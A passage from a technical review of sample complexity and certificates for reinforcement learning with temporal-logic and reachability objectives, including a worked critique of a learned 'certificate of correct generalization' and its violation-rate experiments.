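The basic example has a state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the state stays the same. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to one, while the best policy in each succeeds with probability one. So for ε below one half, no policy is within ε of optimal in both, and an algorithm needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples to find out which environment it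 is in.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to every requirement without a deciding horizon by showing that each one allows some endlessly repeating behaviour whose verdict a later change could still reverse. For example, a car that stays in its lane forever satisfies "never leave the lane", but after any number of steps it may still leave. They then build the two environments around this repetition, with a rare exit from it. They also ran existing learning algorithms on such examples. In the case they report in detail, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which appeared at about the same time, independently proves that some LTL requirements have no PAC algorithm.

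Deadlines and discounting avoid the problem because they make rare events matter less. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that under either one, a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's value only a little. For example, one gate might never open while another opens with probability one in a billion per step. The probability of eventually passing is zero at the first gate and one at the second, so confusing the two gives the largest possible error. The probability of passing within 1,000 steps is zero at the first and only about one in a million at the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for passing is worth nothing at the first and about one ten-millionth at the second. Confusing the gates therefore gives a negligible error under a deadline or discounting.

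### A known lower bound on the probabilities

The obstacle disappears if the tester knows a lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every transition that can occur. With p_min = 0.001, the gate's q is either zero or at least 0.001, so after 3,000 waits without an opening, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the gate never opens.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues use this idea in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) to decide when to stop a simulation. If a run keeps moving among the same few states, it may be trapped there, or it may have missed a rare exit. With p_min = 0.01, the probability of missing an exit from a particular state in 500 visits is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. About 500 visits to each state therefore give 99% confidence that the run is trapped, regardless of how many states the rest of the system has. They regard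 p_min as easy to obtain in many settings, such as chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are usually available, and programs with probabilities written in the code. It is much less clear how anyone could obtain p_min for a car on a public road.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extended the approach to environments in which a policy must still be chosen. Even on some chains with 12 states, an earlier method with the same assumption would have needed to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. The new algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes because it estimates the transition probabilities explicitly. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) later used better confidence intervals and knowledge of which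 transitions exist to cut the number of samples by up to a factor of about 100.

**From a learned model to the true one.** Akshay and colleagues use p_min to learn a certificate. Their procedure first estimates all transition probabilities from samples, which gives a learned model P′. Let η be the total error, the sum of |P − P′| over all states, actions and next states. On the learned model, the procedure then computes the expected number of steps to the goal:

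V(s) = 0 in the goal, and V(s) = 1 + E′[V(s′) | s] elsewhere,

where E′ is the expectation under P′. In the learned model V falls by exactly 1 per step, so it is a ranking supermartingale there. In the true environment the expected next value can be higher, but by no more than Bη, where B is the largest value of V. V therefore falls by at least 1 − Bη in the true environment, and the certificate carries over if

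Bη < 1.

This condition needs no p_min, but nobody can plan an experiment around it, because B is unknown until the model has been learned. The bound p_min limits B in advance. Let D be the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the goal by its shortest path. From every state, the run follows such a path with probability at least p_min^D. If it fails, it gets a new chance within D steps, so the expected time to the goal is at most D/p_min^D. In the learned model, some probabilities may be lower than the true ones. As long as η is at most p_min/2, every real transition keeps an estimated probability of at least p_min/2, which gives B ≤ D/(p_min/2)^D. The certificate is therefore sure to carry over if

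η < (p_min/2)^D / D.

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the threshold is 0.05⁵/5, or one part in 16 million. Estimating a single transition of probability 0.1 with a standard error that small takes about 23 trillion samples. This number grows exponentially with D. The tester doesn't know D either, only that it is less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is unavoidable.

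The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ over the samples, V is a valid certificate and therefore proves that the policy succeeds with probability one. As with the zero-failure bound, the confidence applies to the procedure. At δ = 0.05, the procedure returns an invalid V, which proves nothing about the policy, in at most 5% of its applications.

The theorem also assumes that the policy succeeds with probability one from every state, which is usually what the tester wants to find out. With p_min and a complete list of states, the tester can check this with far fewer samples than it takes to learn the certificate, because success with probability one depends only on which transitions exist. Suppose there are six states, one of them the goal, and p_min = 0.1. At most 30 transitions can lead out of the other five states. If the tester samples each of these five states 61 times,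 the probability of missing any particular transition is at most 0.9⁶¹, about 0.16%, and the probability of missing at least one of the 30 is below 5%. So about 300 samples show, with 95% confidence, whether every state has a path to the goal. Learning the certificate takes trillions of samples because it is a function whose inequality must hold numerically at every state, but it also bounds how long the policy takes to reach the goal.

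### Seven test environments

Akshay and colleagues examined how conservative the condition Bη < 1 is in practice. For each of seven small environments, they computed V on one model, slightly changed the model's transition probabilities, and treated the result as the true environment. V is a valid certificate for that environment if its smallest expected drop over all states outside the goal is positive.

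| Environment | η | B | Guaranteed drop, 1 − Bη | Actual smallest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state cycle, all forward steps 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Four-state cycle, one forward step 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Four-state cycle, forward steps 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Five states without loops back | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Grid of 3 × 3 cells | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
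| Six-state chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

The certificate remained valid in all seven environments, although the condition guaranteed this in only four. In the 100-state environment, one rare transition raises the expected time to the goal to more than 10,000 steps, so the condition would require a total error below about 0.00009. The actual error was more than a hundred times larger, yet V still fell by at least 0.96 at every state.

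The condition is so strict because it multiplies the total error by the largest value of V anywhere. But the probabilities at each state still sum to one after the change, so moving probability from one next state to another alters the expectation only by the amount moved times the difference in V between those two states. If the possible next states have similar values of V, the expectation changes little even when B is large.

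These tests involve no sampling, and each one tries a single change to the probabilities, whereas the condition covers every change of the same total size. For the first environment, the condition's warning was justified, because a different, smaller change would have broken the certificate. V is 150, 200 and 150 at the three states outside the goal. At the third of these states, the expected next value in the learned model is 149. Only the goal has a value below 150, so the car must move there from the third state with probability at least 1/150, or about 0.0067. Suppose that in the true environment, 0.0066 of this probability goes to the state with value 200 instead. The total error is 0.0132, less than the 0.0167 in the test, and the goal can still be reached. But the expected next value rises by 0.0066 × 200 = 1.32 to 150.32, so V no longer falls in expectation.

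### Guarantees in the limit

Without a known p_min, an algorithm can still guarantee that it will eventually find the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works in stages. Stage k uses 1/2^k as the guess for p_min, as the permitted error probability, and as the permitted distance from the best success probability. After finitely many stages the guess is at or below the true p_min, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Once the permitted distance is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best success probabilities among these policies, any of them within that distance of the best is optimal.

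With probability one, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies from some stage onwards. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that an algorithm that never estimates the transition probabilities converges to the best success probabilities in environments where no policy can avoid both the goal and the failure states forever. They consider a guarantee in the limit close to the best possible for such requirements. But the stage from which the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues outputs only optimal policies depends on p_min and on the gap between the best policies. Both are unknown, so a user who stops after any given stage can't tell whether the algorithm has reached that point.

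## A certificate fitted to demonstrations: what its theorem proves

The certificates described so far cover a single task, and proofs that use them require a model of the environment or enough samples to learn one. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal have proposed a certificate that covers a whole inductive task family and needs neither. They call it a certificate of correct generalization and fit it to demonstrations (recorded runs) on the first four or five tasks.

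In *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2025) claim that a certificate fitted to demonstrations exists if and only if the policies succeed with probability one on every task in the family, from a randomly drawn start. This theorem is false, and a car that circles forever from half of its starts is a counterexample. The paper was presented at AAAI's *8th Workshop on Generalization in Planning (GenPlan)* (2025), a non-archival workshop that welcomed work in progress. In their preprint of May 2026, Subramanian and colleagues claim only that if a certificate exists, the demonstrations themselves satisfy their tasks, which is correct.

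### How the tasks are related

Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of an inductive task family in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*. In one of their examples, a robot moves a pile of boxes from one place to another, one box per task. Each task leaves the old pile one box lower and the new pile one box higher, so the same update always leads to the next task. With eight boxes, they trained on the first four tasks, and the resulting policies also moved the remaining four boxes.

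They base their method on the hypothesis that related tasks have related policies, and they give an example where this fails. An agent has to pass through one of two intermediate regions and then reach a goal without touching any obstacle. Its starting region moves one unit to the right with each task. Up to task 4 the agent has to pass through the first intermediate region, but from task 5 onwards it has to use the second. The required policy therefore changes abruptly at task 5, even though the starting region moves by the same small step as before. Five successful runs on tasks 0 to 4 would not reveal this change.

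### Four conditions on recorded runs

Let V(s, i) be the certificate's value at state s in task i. The environment is deterministic, and each training task has one or more demonstrations. In the 2026 version, V has to meet four conditions:

- Non-negativity: V(s, i) ≥ 0 at every safe state s on a demonstration of task i.
- Decrease within a task: for each task i there is a margin cᵢ > 0 such that V falls by more than cᵢ at every step of every demonstration until it reaches the goal, without becoming negative.
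- Decrease across tasks: V is higher at the goal of any demonstration of task i than at the start of any demonstration of task i + 1.
- Negativity at unsafe states: V(s, i) < 0 at every unsafe state s and for every i, whether or not a demonstration goes there.

Suppose each task has one four-step demonstration. The following values meet the first three conditions, and each further task halves them again.

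| Task | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.15 |

V starts at 1 and never becomes negative on a demonstration, so its decreases across all tasks add up to at most 1. If every task in an infinite family has a demonstration, the margins cᵢ must therefore tend to zero, and no single margin can work for the whole family.

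The preprint's formula for the decrease across tasks doesn't match the sentence introducing it. The formula compares goal values in task i with goal values in task i + 1, but the sentence, like the training procedure, compares them with start values in task i + 1. The sentence's requirement is stricter because V decreases from start to goal. For example, if V falls from 10 to 5 in task 0 and from 9 to 4 in task 1, it satisfies the formula, because 5 is more than 4, but not the sentence's requirement, because 5 is less than 9. The discrepancy affects which functions count as certificates but not the theorem, whose proof never uses the decrease across tasks.

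For a task without demonstrations, only the negativity condition applies. If we take any certificate for five training tasks and change its values for all later tasks to 7 at every safe state and −1 at every unsafe one, it is still a certificate. Yet in a sixth task its value would never fall, however well the car drove. The definition therefore places no requirement on progress in unseen tasks. Whether a trained V is useful in those tasks depends on how the neural network extrapolates, which has to be tested by experiment.

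### The 2026 theorem

**Theorem.** If a certificate exists for a set of demonstrations, every demonstration reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state.

**Proof.** Follow one demonstration of task i. Its start s₀ is safe, so V(s₀, i) ≥ 0. Until the goal, every step lowers V by more than cᵢ and leaves it non-negative. This can happen at most V(s₀, i)/cᵢ times, so the demonstration reaches the goal. V is non-negative at every state up to that point and negative at every unsafe state, so none of those states is unsafe. ∎

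The argument is the same as for a car that never slips, applied to one recorded drive at a time. It assumes that the demonstration continues for as long as necessary, like the infinite trajectories in the definition. A recording that stops after two steps, with values 10, 9 and 8, meets the decrease condition at both steps without reaching the goal. In practice, Subramanian and colleagues train on finite recordings, and a successful one ends when it first reaches the goal. They therefore know that it succeeded before they fit V, so the theorem's conclusion is one of their inputs and counts as observed success in the ranking of claims given at the outset.

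The training data also contain crashes, which the theorem can't cover. A run that crashes includes a step from the last safe state to the first unsafe one. The decrease condition requires V to be non-negative after this step, but the negativity condition requires it to be negative. No function can satisfy both, so a set that includes even one crash has no certificate. The theorem applies only to the successful recordings, and the crashes teach the network which states are unsafe.

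### The 2025 theorem and a car that circles

The workshop version has no unsafe states and only one demonstration per task, ζᵢ for task i. Subramanian and colleagues assume in the definition that ζᵢ reaches the goal. V has to be non-negative at every state of the environment, and it has to fall by at least cᵢ between consecutive states of ζᵢ outside the goal. Its value at the end of one demonstration must be at least as high as at the start of the next. The theorem then says that a certificate exists if and only if

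Pr[ζᵢ satisfies task i] = 1 for every i,

where ζᵢ is the run of a policy πᵢ from a start drawn at random from the starting distribution ηᵢ.

The symbol ζᵢ stands for one particular run in the definition, but in the theorem it stands for a random run that could begin anywhere in the support of ηᵢ. The first half of the proof uses the non-negativity and decrease of V to conclude that the run reaches the goal in finitely many steps. This holds for the particular run, because V decreases along it. It doesn't follow for runs from other starts, because the definition doesn't require V to decrease along them.

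In a counterexample, a car starts at a position drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The policy drives to the goal in four steps from any position below 0.5, but from 0.5 or above it turns into a roundabout and circles forever. The only demonstration starts at 0.2 and reaches the goal. V takes the values 1.00, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 from the table at the demonstration's five states, and is zero at every other state.

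For each later task, the whole scene, including the starts, the goal and the roundabout, moves one unit to the left. Each of these tasks has one demonstration, recorded from the position that corresponds to 0.2, and uses the next row of the table. V is then non-negative everywhere, falls at every step of every demonstration, and is lower at the start of each task than at the previous goal. V therefore meets all the conditions of the theorem, which says the car should succeed with probability one, but the car succeeds with probability one half in every task.

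The example does not depend on the value one half. If the policy reached the goal only from 0.2, the same V would still be a certificate, even though the probability of success would be zero.

The proof still fails under a more generous reading of the definition, because its two halves need different definitions of a certificate. Subramanian and colleagues remark that the decrease condition makes the distance shrink "as the policy executes from any state". If the formal condition required this, the circling car would have no certificate, because V would have to fall by cᵢ forever, and the first half of the proof would be correct. But the second half constructs a certificate that is zero at every state off the demonstration. V can't fall below zero, so this function violates the stronger condition wherever the policy passes through such a state outside the goal.

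Akshay and colleagues handle this point correctly in their 2026 paper on unknown environments, which Bansal also co-authored. They call the words "from every state" essential to their own theorem on ranking supermartingales. They also explain that setting V to zero at hopeless states doesn't help, because a run that can no longer reach the goal stays among hopeless states, where V would have to keep falling.

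More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't expose the circling either. Suppose a tester records the car from 1,000 random starts. About 500 runs arrive, and about 500 are still circling when the recording stops. The 2026 procedure of Subramanian and colleagues leaves out runs that neither arrive nor crash, because a longer recording might have shown a success. This is a fair reason not to call such runs failures, but leaving them out removes the evidence of the circling. The remaining demonstrations all succeed, and a single V can meet the conditions on all of them.

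The recordings also come from a planner, not the policies under evaluation. If a tester recorded the policy itself from independent random starts, kept every run, and found that all of them reached the goal, they could apply the zero-failure bound without any certificate.

### Every successful demonstration has a certificate

The second half of the 2025 proof shows how little the existence of a certificate means. Choose any decreasing sequence of positive numbers x₀ > x₁ > x₂ > …, and let the demonstration of task i have lᵢ steps. At its j-th state, set

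V = xᵢ₊₁ + (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)·(lᵢ − j)/lᵢ,

and let V be zero everywhere else. The factor lᵢ − j is the number of steps left until the goal, so V merely counts down the remaining steps on a scale that runs from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁. With four steps, x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.5, the values are 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, and the next task continues from 0.5. The 2026 version requires a strict drop between tasks, which takes only a slightly higher value at each goal, as in the table above. Where there are unsafe states, V can be −1 at all of them.

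The construction needs only one successful demonstration per task, with at least one step and no repeated states. It uses no information about the policy, the environment or the other starts. Every demonstration that meets these conditions has a certificate, so learning that the certificate exists adds nothing to having watched the demonstration succeed.

The restriction on repeated states is necessary. Suppose a car stands still for one step at a junction and then drives on to the goal. V would have to decrease between two identical states, which is impossible, so this successful run has no certificate. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy that picks its action from the current state alone can't produce such a run, because once it returned to an earlier state outside the goal, it would repeat the same loop forever. A planner can produce one because it may choose a different action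 on the second visit.

Several demonstrations of the same task can conflict. If one passes through state u and then v on its way to the goal, and another through v and then u, V would have to be both higher and lower at u than at v. Only such loops rule out a certificate. If the demonstrated steps of a task form no loop, let V at each state be the length of the longest demonstrated route from there to the goal, rescaled to fit between the neighbouring tasks. V then falls at every step of every demonstration. On a continuous road, two runs from different random starts will rarely pass through exactly the same state before the goal, let alone form a loop, so the 500 successful runs of the half-circling car have a certificate for the same reason that one run does.

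### Conditions that would restore the stronger claim

The 2025 conclusion would hold if its conditions covered the same runs as the conclusion. For every task index i and almost every start under ηᵢ (all except a set of probability zero), V must be non-negative along the whole run of πᵢ and decrease by at least some c > 0 at each step until the run reaches the goal. The margin c may depend on the start but must stay constant throughout the run.

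From any such start s₀, the run arrives within V(s₀, i)/c steps, so the policy succeeds with probability one. In the counterexample, no V can meet the new condition, because half of the starts lead to the roundabout, where V would have to fall by c at every step forever.

The converse also holds if the environment is deterministic and each πᵢ picks its action from the current state. Suppose πᵢ succeeds with probability one, and let n(s) be the number of steps it needs from state s to reach the goal. Define

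V(s, i) = (1 − 0.4·2^(−n(s)))·2⁻ⁱ,

and let V be zero at states from which πᵢ never arrives. V is 0.6·2⁻ⁱ at the goal and less than 2⁻ⁱ everywhere else, so the next task starts below the previous goal value. When n steps remain, the next step lowers V by 0.4·2⁻ⁿ·2⁻ⁱ. On a run of N steps the smallest fall is the first, 0.4·2⁻ᴺ·2⁻ⁱ, which is positive and can serve as the margin for that run. With the corrected condition, then, "if and only if" is justified.

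"Almost every start" and "every task index" are separate requirements. Checking every start in the first five tasks would prove success with probability one there, but nothing about the sixth. Checking one start in every task would miss the roundabout. Replacing "almost every start" with "every start in the support" would give an all-states guarantee. Recordings alone, without a model of the environment, are not enough for any of these checks.

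### From the conditions to a training loss

To find V, Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions on the recorded runs. Each run ends at its first visit to the goal or to an unsafe state, and contributes up to four kinds of penalty:

- λ_safe·max{0, −V(sⱼ, i)} at each safe state sⱼ, for non-negativity;
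- max{0, V(sⱼ₊₁, i) + cᵢ − V(sⱼ, i)} for each step between two safe states, for the decrease within a task;
- max{0, V(start of task i + 1) + cᵢ − V(goal of task i)} for each pair of a run that reached the goal and a run of the next task, for the decrease across tasks;
- λ_unsafe·max{0, V(sⱼ, i)} at each unsafe state, for negativity.

The weights λ_safe and λ_unsafe control how much violations at safe and unsafe states count. If cᵢ is 0.1, a step that takes V from 0.9 to 0.75 incurs no penalty, a step to 0.85 incurs a penalty of 0.05, and a step to 1.0 incurs a penalty of 0.2.

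The loss can be small even when the conditions are far from holding. Suppose V is zero at every state in every task, so it contains no information about the car. The penalty for non-negativity is then zero, and so is the penalty at unsafe states, because max{0, 0} is zero. The loss consists only of cᵢ for each step and for each pair of runs in neighbouring tasks. With a margin of 0.001, each of these terms is 0.001, although V violates the decrease condition at every step and the negativity condition at every unsafe state. Subramanian and colleagues use the falling loss curve in their 2025 experiments as a sanity check on training, but such a curve can level off at a low value while a great many violations remain.

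Even with a loss of exactly zero, V can be zero at an unsafe state, where the definition requires a negative value. The proof's inference from V ≥ 0 to safety would then fail. Penalising any value above −0.1, say, would rule this out at the unsafe states in the training data.

The definition also requires V to be negative at every unsafe state in every task, including those outside the data. But training uses only one unsafe state from each crash, the one where the recording ends, and only crashes in the first four or five tasks count. If the experimenters know exactly where the obstacle is, they can set V to −1 inside it by hand instead of learning this condition. This doesn't affect the conditions on the successful runs.

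Crashes also affect training because the penalty for failing to decrease applies to every step between two safe states, including the steps leading to a collision. The loss therefore favors a V that falls steadily as the car approaches the obstacle, just as it does when the car approaches the goal. Up to the last step before impact, we can't tell from a falling V which of the two the car is approaching.

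The choice of network further weakens the connection to the theorem. The certificate in the definition depends only on the state and the task, but Subramanian and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a run state by state and keeps a memory of earlier states. Its output at a state can therefore depend on how the car got there. Such a network could learn to lower its output a little at every step, whatever the car does. It would then meet the decrease condition on the demonstrations, and also on a run where the car drives in circles, until the output reached zero. The loss doesn't penalise this behaviour, though nobody has shown that the trained networks learn it.

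### The missing check

Fitting a certificate to recorded runs is a reasonable way to find a candidate. In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021) use a penalty of the same form to prove that programs terminate. They record how a program's variables change, then train a small network whose output is never negative and should fall by a fixed amount after each pass through a loop.

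One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x is less than y or less than z. They illustrate the training with two recordings. The first has y = −3 and z = 10, and x runs from 5 to 10. The second has y = 3 and z = −5, and x runs from −2 to 3. The function

max{y − x, 0} + max{z − x, 0}

takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 on both recordings, so its loss is zero. But so is the loss of max{10 − x, 0}, which falls by 1 at each of the ten recorded steps. This second function proves nothing. If the loop starts with x = 10 and y = 20, it runs for ten more passes while the function stays at zero.

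The recordings don't distinguish between the two functions. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore pass every trained network to a solver, a program that checks whether the required decrease holds for all possible values of the variables. It accepts the first function, and it would have to reject max{10 − x, 0}. They claim termination only after this check. They proved termination this way for more than 75% of a standard set of test problems, mostly with fewer than ten neurons and at most a thousand recorded runs. The solver needs the code of the program being checked, just as the grid check for a control policy needs the equation of motion.

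A training loss of zero can also prove that a certificate is valid if the loss covers whole regions rather than sampled states. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divide the state space into cells and bound the worst violation of the certificate's conditions in each cell. Their loss is the sum of these bounds. When it reaches zero, V meets the conditions at every state, and the conditions that require a strict inequality include a small margin. The method relies on knowing the equations that govern the system, and the number of cells limits it to about five state variables. Without such bounds, a learned certificate remains a candidate, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) also stresses.

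Subramanian's summary of his doctoral work, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2026), describes the certificates as a way to assess and diagnose generalization. He next plans a loop between a learner and a verifier, in which violations of the certificate would guide corrections to the rule that generates policies for new tasks. This could improve the policies, but a proof would still require verifying the certificate itself, as the verifier does in the loop of Lechner and colleagues and in the similar one in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022).

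## The same certificate on unseen tasks

A certificate V fitted to demonstrations on five tasks proves nothing about a sixth, but Subramanian and colleagues use it as a test on later tasks from the same family. They run an agent on these tasks and count the states at which V violates its four conditions. They conclude that agents with fewer violations generalize better.

### Counting violations

The agent runs once on each test task, and the experimenters evaluate V along the run. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of states. If the agent crashes, every remaining step of the run counts as a violation, regardless of V's values.

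With five training tasks, the network learns from task indices 0 to 4 and extrapolates to indices 5 to 19. A violation on those later tasks may mean that the agent drives badly or that V extrapolates badly, and the violation rate doesn't show which. Scoring a planner's successful runs on the test tasks would help, because violations on those runs could only come from errors in V. The preprint doesn't report this comparison.

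The definition also leaves the margin for a test task unspecified, requiring only that some positive margin exist for each task. On any finite run where V falls at every step, half the smallest fall is such a margin. Unless the tester chooses a margin beforehand, the condition therefore requires only that V fall at every step, by any amount.

### Ten algorithms in four environments

The experiments use these families of tasks, each with and without an obstacle except where the table says otherwise:

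| Environment | State variables | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 5 | 15 | start, goal or both |
| Car2D, a simplified car (results given with obstacles) | 2 | 5 | 15 | start, goal or both |
| Reacher, a two-link arm that moves boxes | 2 | 4 | 6 | start and goal |
| Fetch-Reach, a robotic arm with seven joints | 8 | 4 | 6 | start |

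Subramanian and colleagues compare ten algorithms. Four are standard methods with no special mechanism for generalization: PPO (proximal policy optimization), ARS (augmented random search) and two variants of ARS. PSMP and GenRL exploit the regular change from one task to the next. MAML and VariBAD are meta-learning methods, which train on several tasks so they can adapt to new ones. C-Learning and HER take the goal as an input to the policy. The experimenters train all ten algorithms on the same tasks, score them with one certificate per family, and repeat everything ten times.

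Without obstacles, GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low violation rates, while ARS and PPO did poorly in every experiment. In the 2025 workshop version, which had no obstacles, Subramanian and colleagues report violations at 4.56% of steps for GenRL on the car and 3.57% for VariBAD on Reacher, counting training and unseen tasks together. A plot for Fetch-Reach shows 26.81%, which they attribute to poor generalization. Among the bars comparing algorithms, they highlight one with 15 of 15 unseen tasks and 4.83% violations, and another with 0 of 15 and 92.93%.

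The low rates are evidence that extrapolation can work, since V kept falling on most steps of tasks it had never been fitted to. A network with memory could lower its output at every step regardless of the driving, but it would then give every agent the same low rate. The 2026 certificates were each applied to all ten algorithms, and their rates differed between agents, which eases this worry.

The workshop version's task counts are harder to interpret because it defines them in two ways. Its list of metrics says that an agent solves a task by reaching the goal, but its explanation of the bars counts a task as "passed" if the violation rate is low enough. Under the second definition, it would follow from the definition that 15 of 15 tasks pass when violations are few and 0 of 15 pass when they are many. The 2026 preprint compares the violation rate with the number of unseen tasks the policy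 actually solves.

With obstacles, most algorithms solved few unseen tasks, and some runs on the car and Fetch-Reach had violation rates above 90%. Results on Car2D were similarly poor, so Subramanian and colleagues conclude that obstacles are hard even in simple settings. But much of the agreement between low success and high violation rates comes from counting every step after a crash as a violation. If a car crashes at step 3 of a 30-step run, the remaining 27 steps alone give a violation rate of 90%, even if V is meaningless. The obstacle-free tasks are therefore the better test of whether V carries information.

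The preprint describes the correlation between violation rates and solved tasks as strong, but gives no coefficient. Even a coefficient near −1 could show only that V separates hopeless agents from excellent ones, which the solved-task counts already show. For example, if five agents solve nothing and have violation rates between 85% and 95%, and five solve everything and have rates between 2% and 8%, the coefficient is below −0.99, whatever the order within each group. A tester would learn more from agents that solve six, eight or ten tasks out of fifteen.

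The violation rate also depends on the choice of demonstrations. In the workshop version, some certificates came from a planner's runs and others from runs of the algorithm under evaluation. The planner's certificates typically gave higher violation rates on the algorithms' runs. Subramanian and colleagues regard the planner's behaviour as ideal and the extra violations as departures from it. Some departures may be mistakes, but an agent can also reach the goal by a different route, so the rate partly measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

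### A limited budget of steps

Since no single margin can work for an infinite family, a V with a fixed margin c must eventually fail even for a perfect agent. How soon this happens depends on the length of the tasks. If task i takes lᵢ steps, then after tasks 0 to m,

0 ≤ V(goal of task m) ≤ V(start of task 0) − c·(l₀ + l₁ + … + lₘ),

and therefore

l₀ + l₁ + … + lₘ ≤ V(start of task 0)/c.

The right side limits the total number of steps across the whole family. If V starts at 100, c is 1 and every task takes 20 steps, five tasks reach that limit. The agent would then produce violations on later tasks even if it solved them all flawlessly.

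For a known, finite number of tasks, a smaller margin is enough. Twenty tasks of 20 steps take 400 steps, so a margin of 0.2 uses up 80 of the 100 and leaves 20 for the drops between tasks. For an infinite family, the margin can shrink from task to task. With cᵢ = 2·2⁻ⁱ, the tasks use up 40, 20, 10 and so on, which never adds up to more than 80. But smaller margins require more precision. In task 19 the margin is about 0.000004, and a network error of that size can turn a proper fall into a violation.

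The 2026 definition permits shrinking margins, but the loss doesn't keep V high enough to continue falling on later tasks. It penalises only falls that are too small, so V can drop to zero by the end of the last training task without penalty. For obstacle-free tasks, the network's final layer replaces negative outputs with zero, so once V reaches zero it can't fall further, and every later step violates the decrease condition. The certificates for tasks with obstacles have no such layer, so V can fall below zero, but then it violates non-negativity at every safe state. The low rates of GenRL and VariBAD suggest that V could still fall in those experiments, although they tested at most fifteen further tasks.

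### False alarms and false passes

A successful run can violate the conditions. Suppose that in the last test task V is the number of grid cells between the car and the goal, counted north–south plus east–west. This V falls by 1 at every step of a direct drive. The goal is ten cells north, but an obstacle blocks the direct way, so the car drives two cells east, ten north and two west. V rises from 10 to 12 and then falls to 0. The car arrives safely after 14 steps, but V rises on two of them, about 14%.

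Because of these violations, V is not a certificate for this run, but the driving may still be fine. A function that counts the cells left along the detour would decrease at all 14 steps. Such false alarms can occur in these families because the start and goal move while the obstacle stays fixed, so a later task may require a detour that no demonstration contained.

Another car might drive steadily towards the obstacle and hit it at step 28 of 30. If V falls until the impact, only the crash and the two steps after it count as violations. This is a rate of 10%, so the car would rank above the one that arrived.

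An unfinished run can have an even lower violation rate. Suppose V starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 at each step, and the test stops after 30 steps with V at 7, before the car reaches its goal. Every state is safe, and V is non-negative and has fallen at every step. The definition makes the comparison with the next task only for runs that reach their goal, so it doesn't apply here and the violation rate is zero.

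If the tester fixed the margin at 0.1 beforehand, a longer run would expose the problem, because the car must either arrive or violate a condition within about 100 steps. If any positive fall is enough, the car can slow down so that the falls shrink towards zero, and never arrive or violate a condition. Reporting arrivals separately, as Subramanian and colleagues do, is therefore essential.

All of this assumes a deterministic environment, where a single rise of V refutes the decrease condition. In a stochastic environment, counting rises can lead us to reject a valid certificate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance is a ranking supermartingale.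 But counting the steps on which the distance rises would give a violation rate of 25%.

Their monitor checks for too many rises instead of any rise. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate will do worse than promised. For the robot, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the promised slip probability of 1/4, these factors average exactly 1, so the bets have no expected gain. If the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long it runs, by the inequality for nonnegative supermartingales used earlier for reach-avoid certificates. If a slope raises the slip probability to 1/2, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

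Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee a limit on false alarms about the certificate's condition, but neither an alarm nor the absence of one shows whether the policy will succeed. Counting how often an extrapolated V violates the condition during runs doesn't show this either, and it comes with no limit on false alarms.

### What fifteen solved tasks would support

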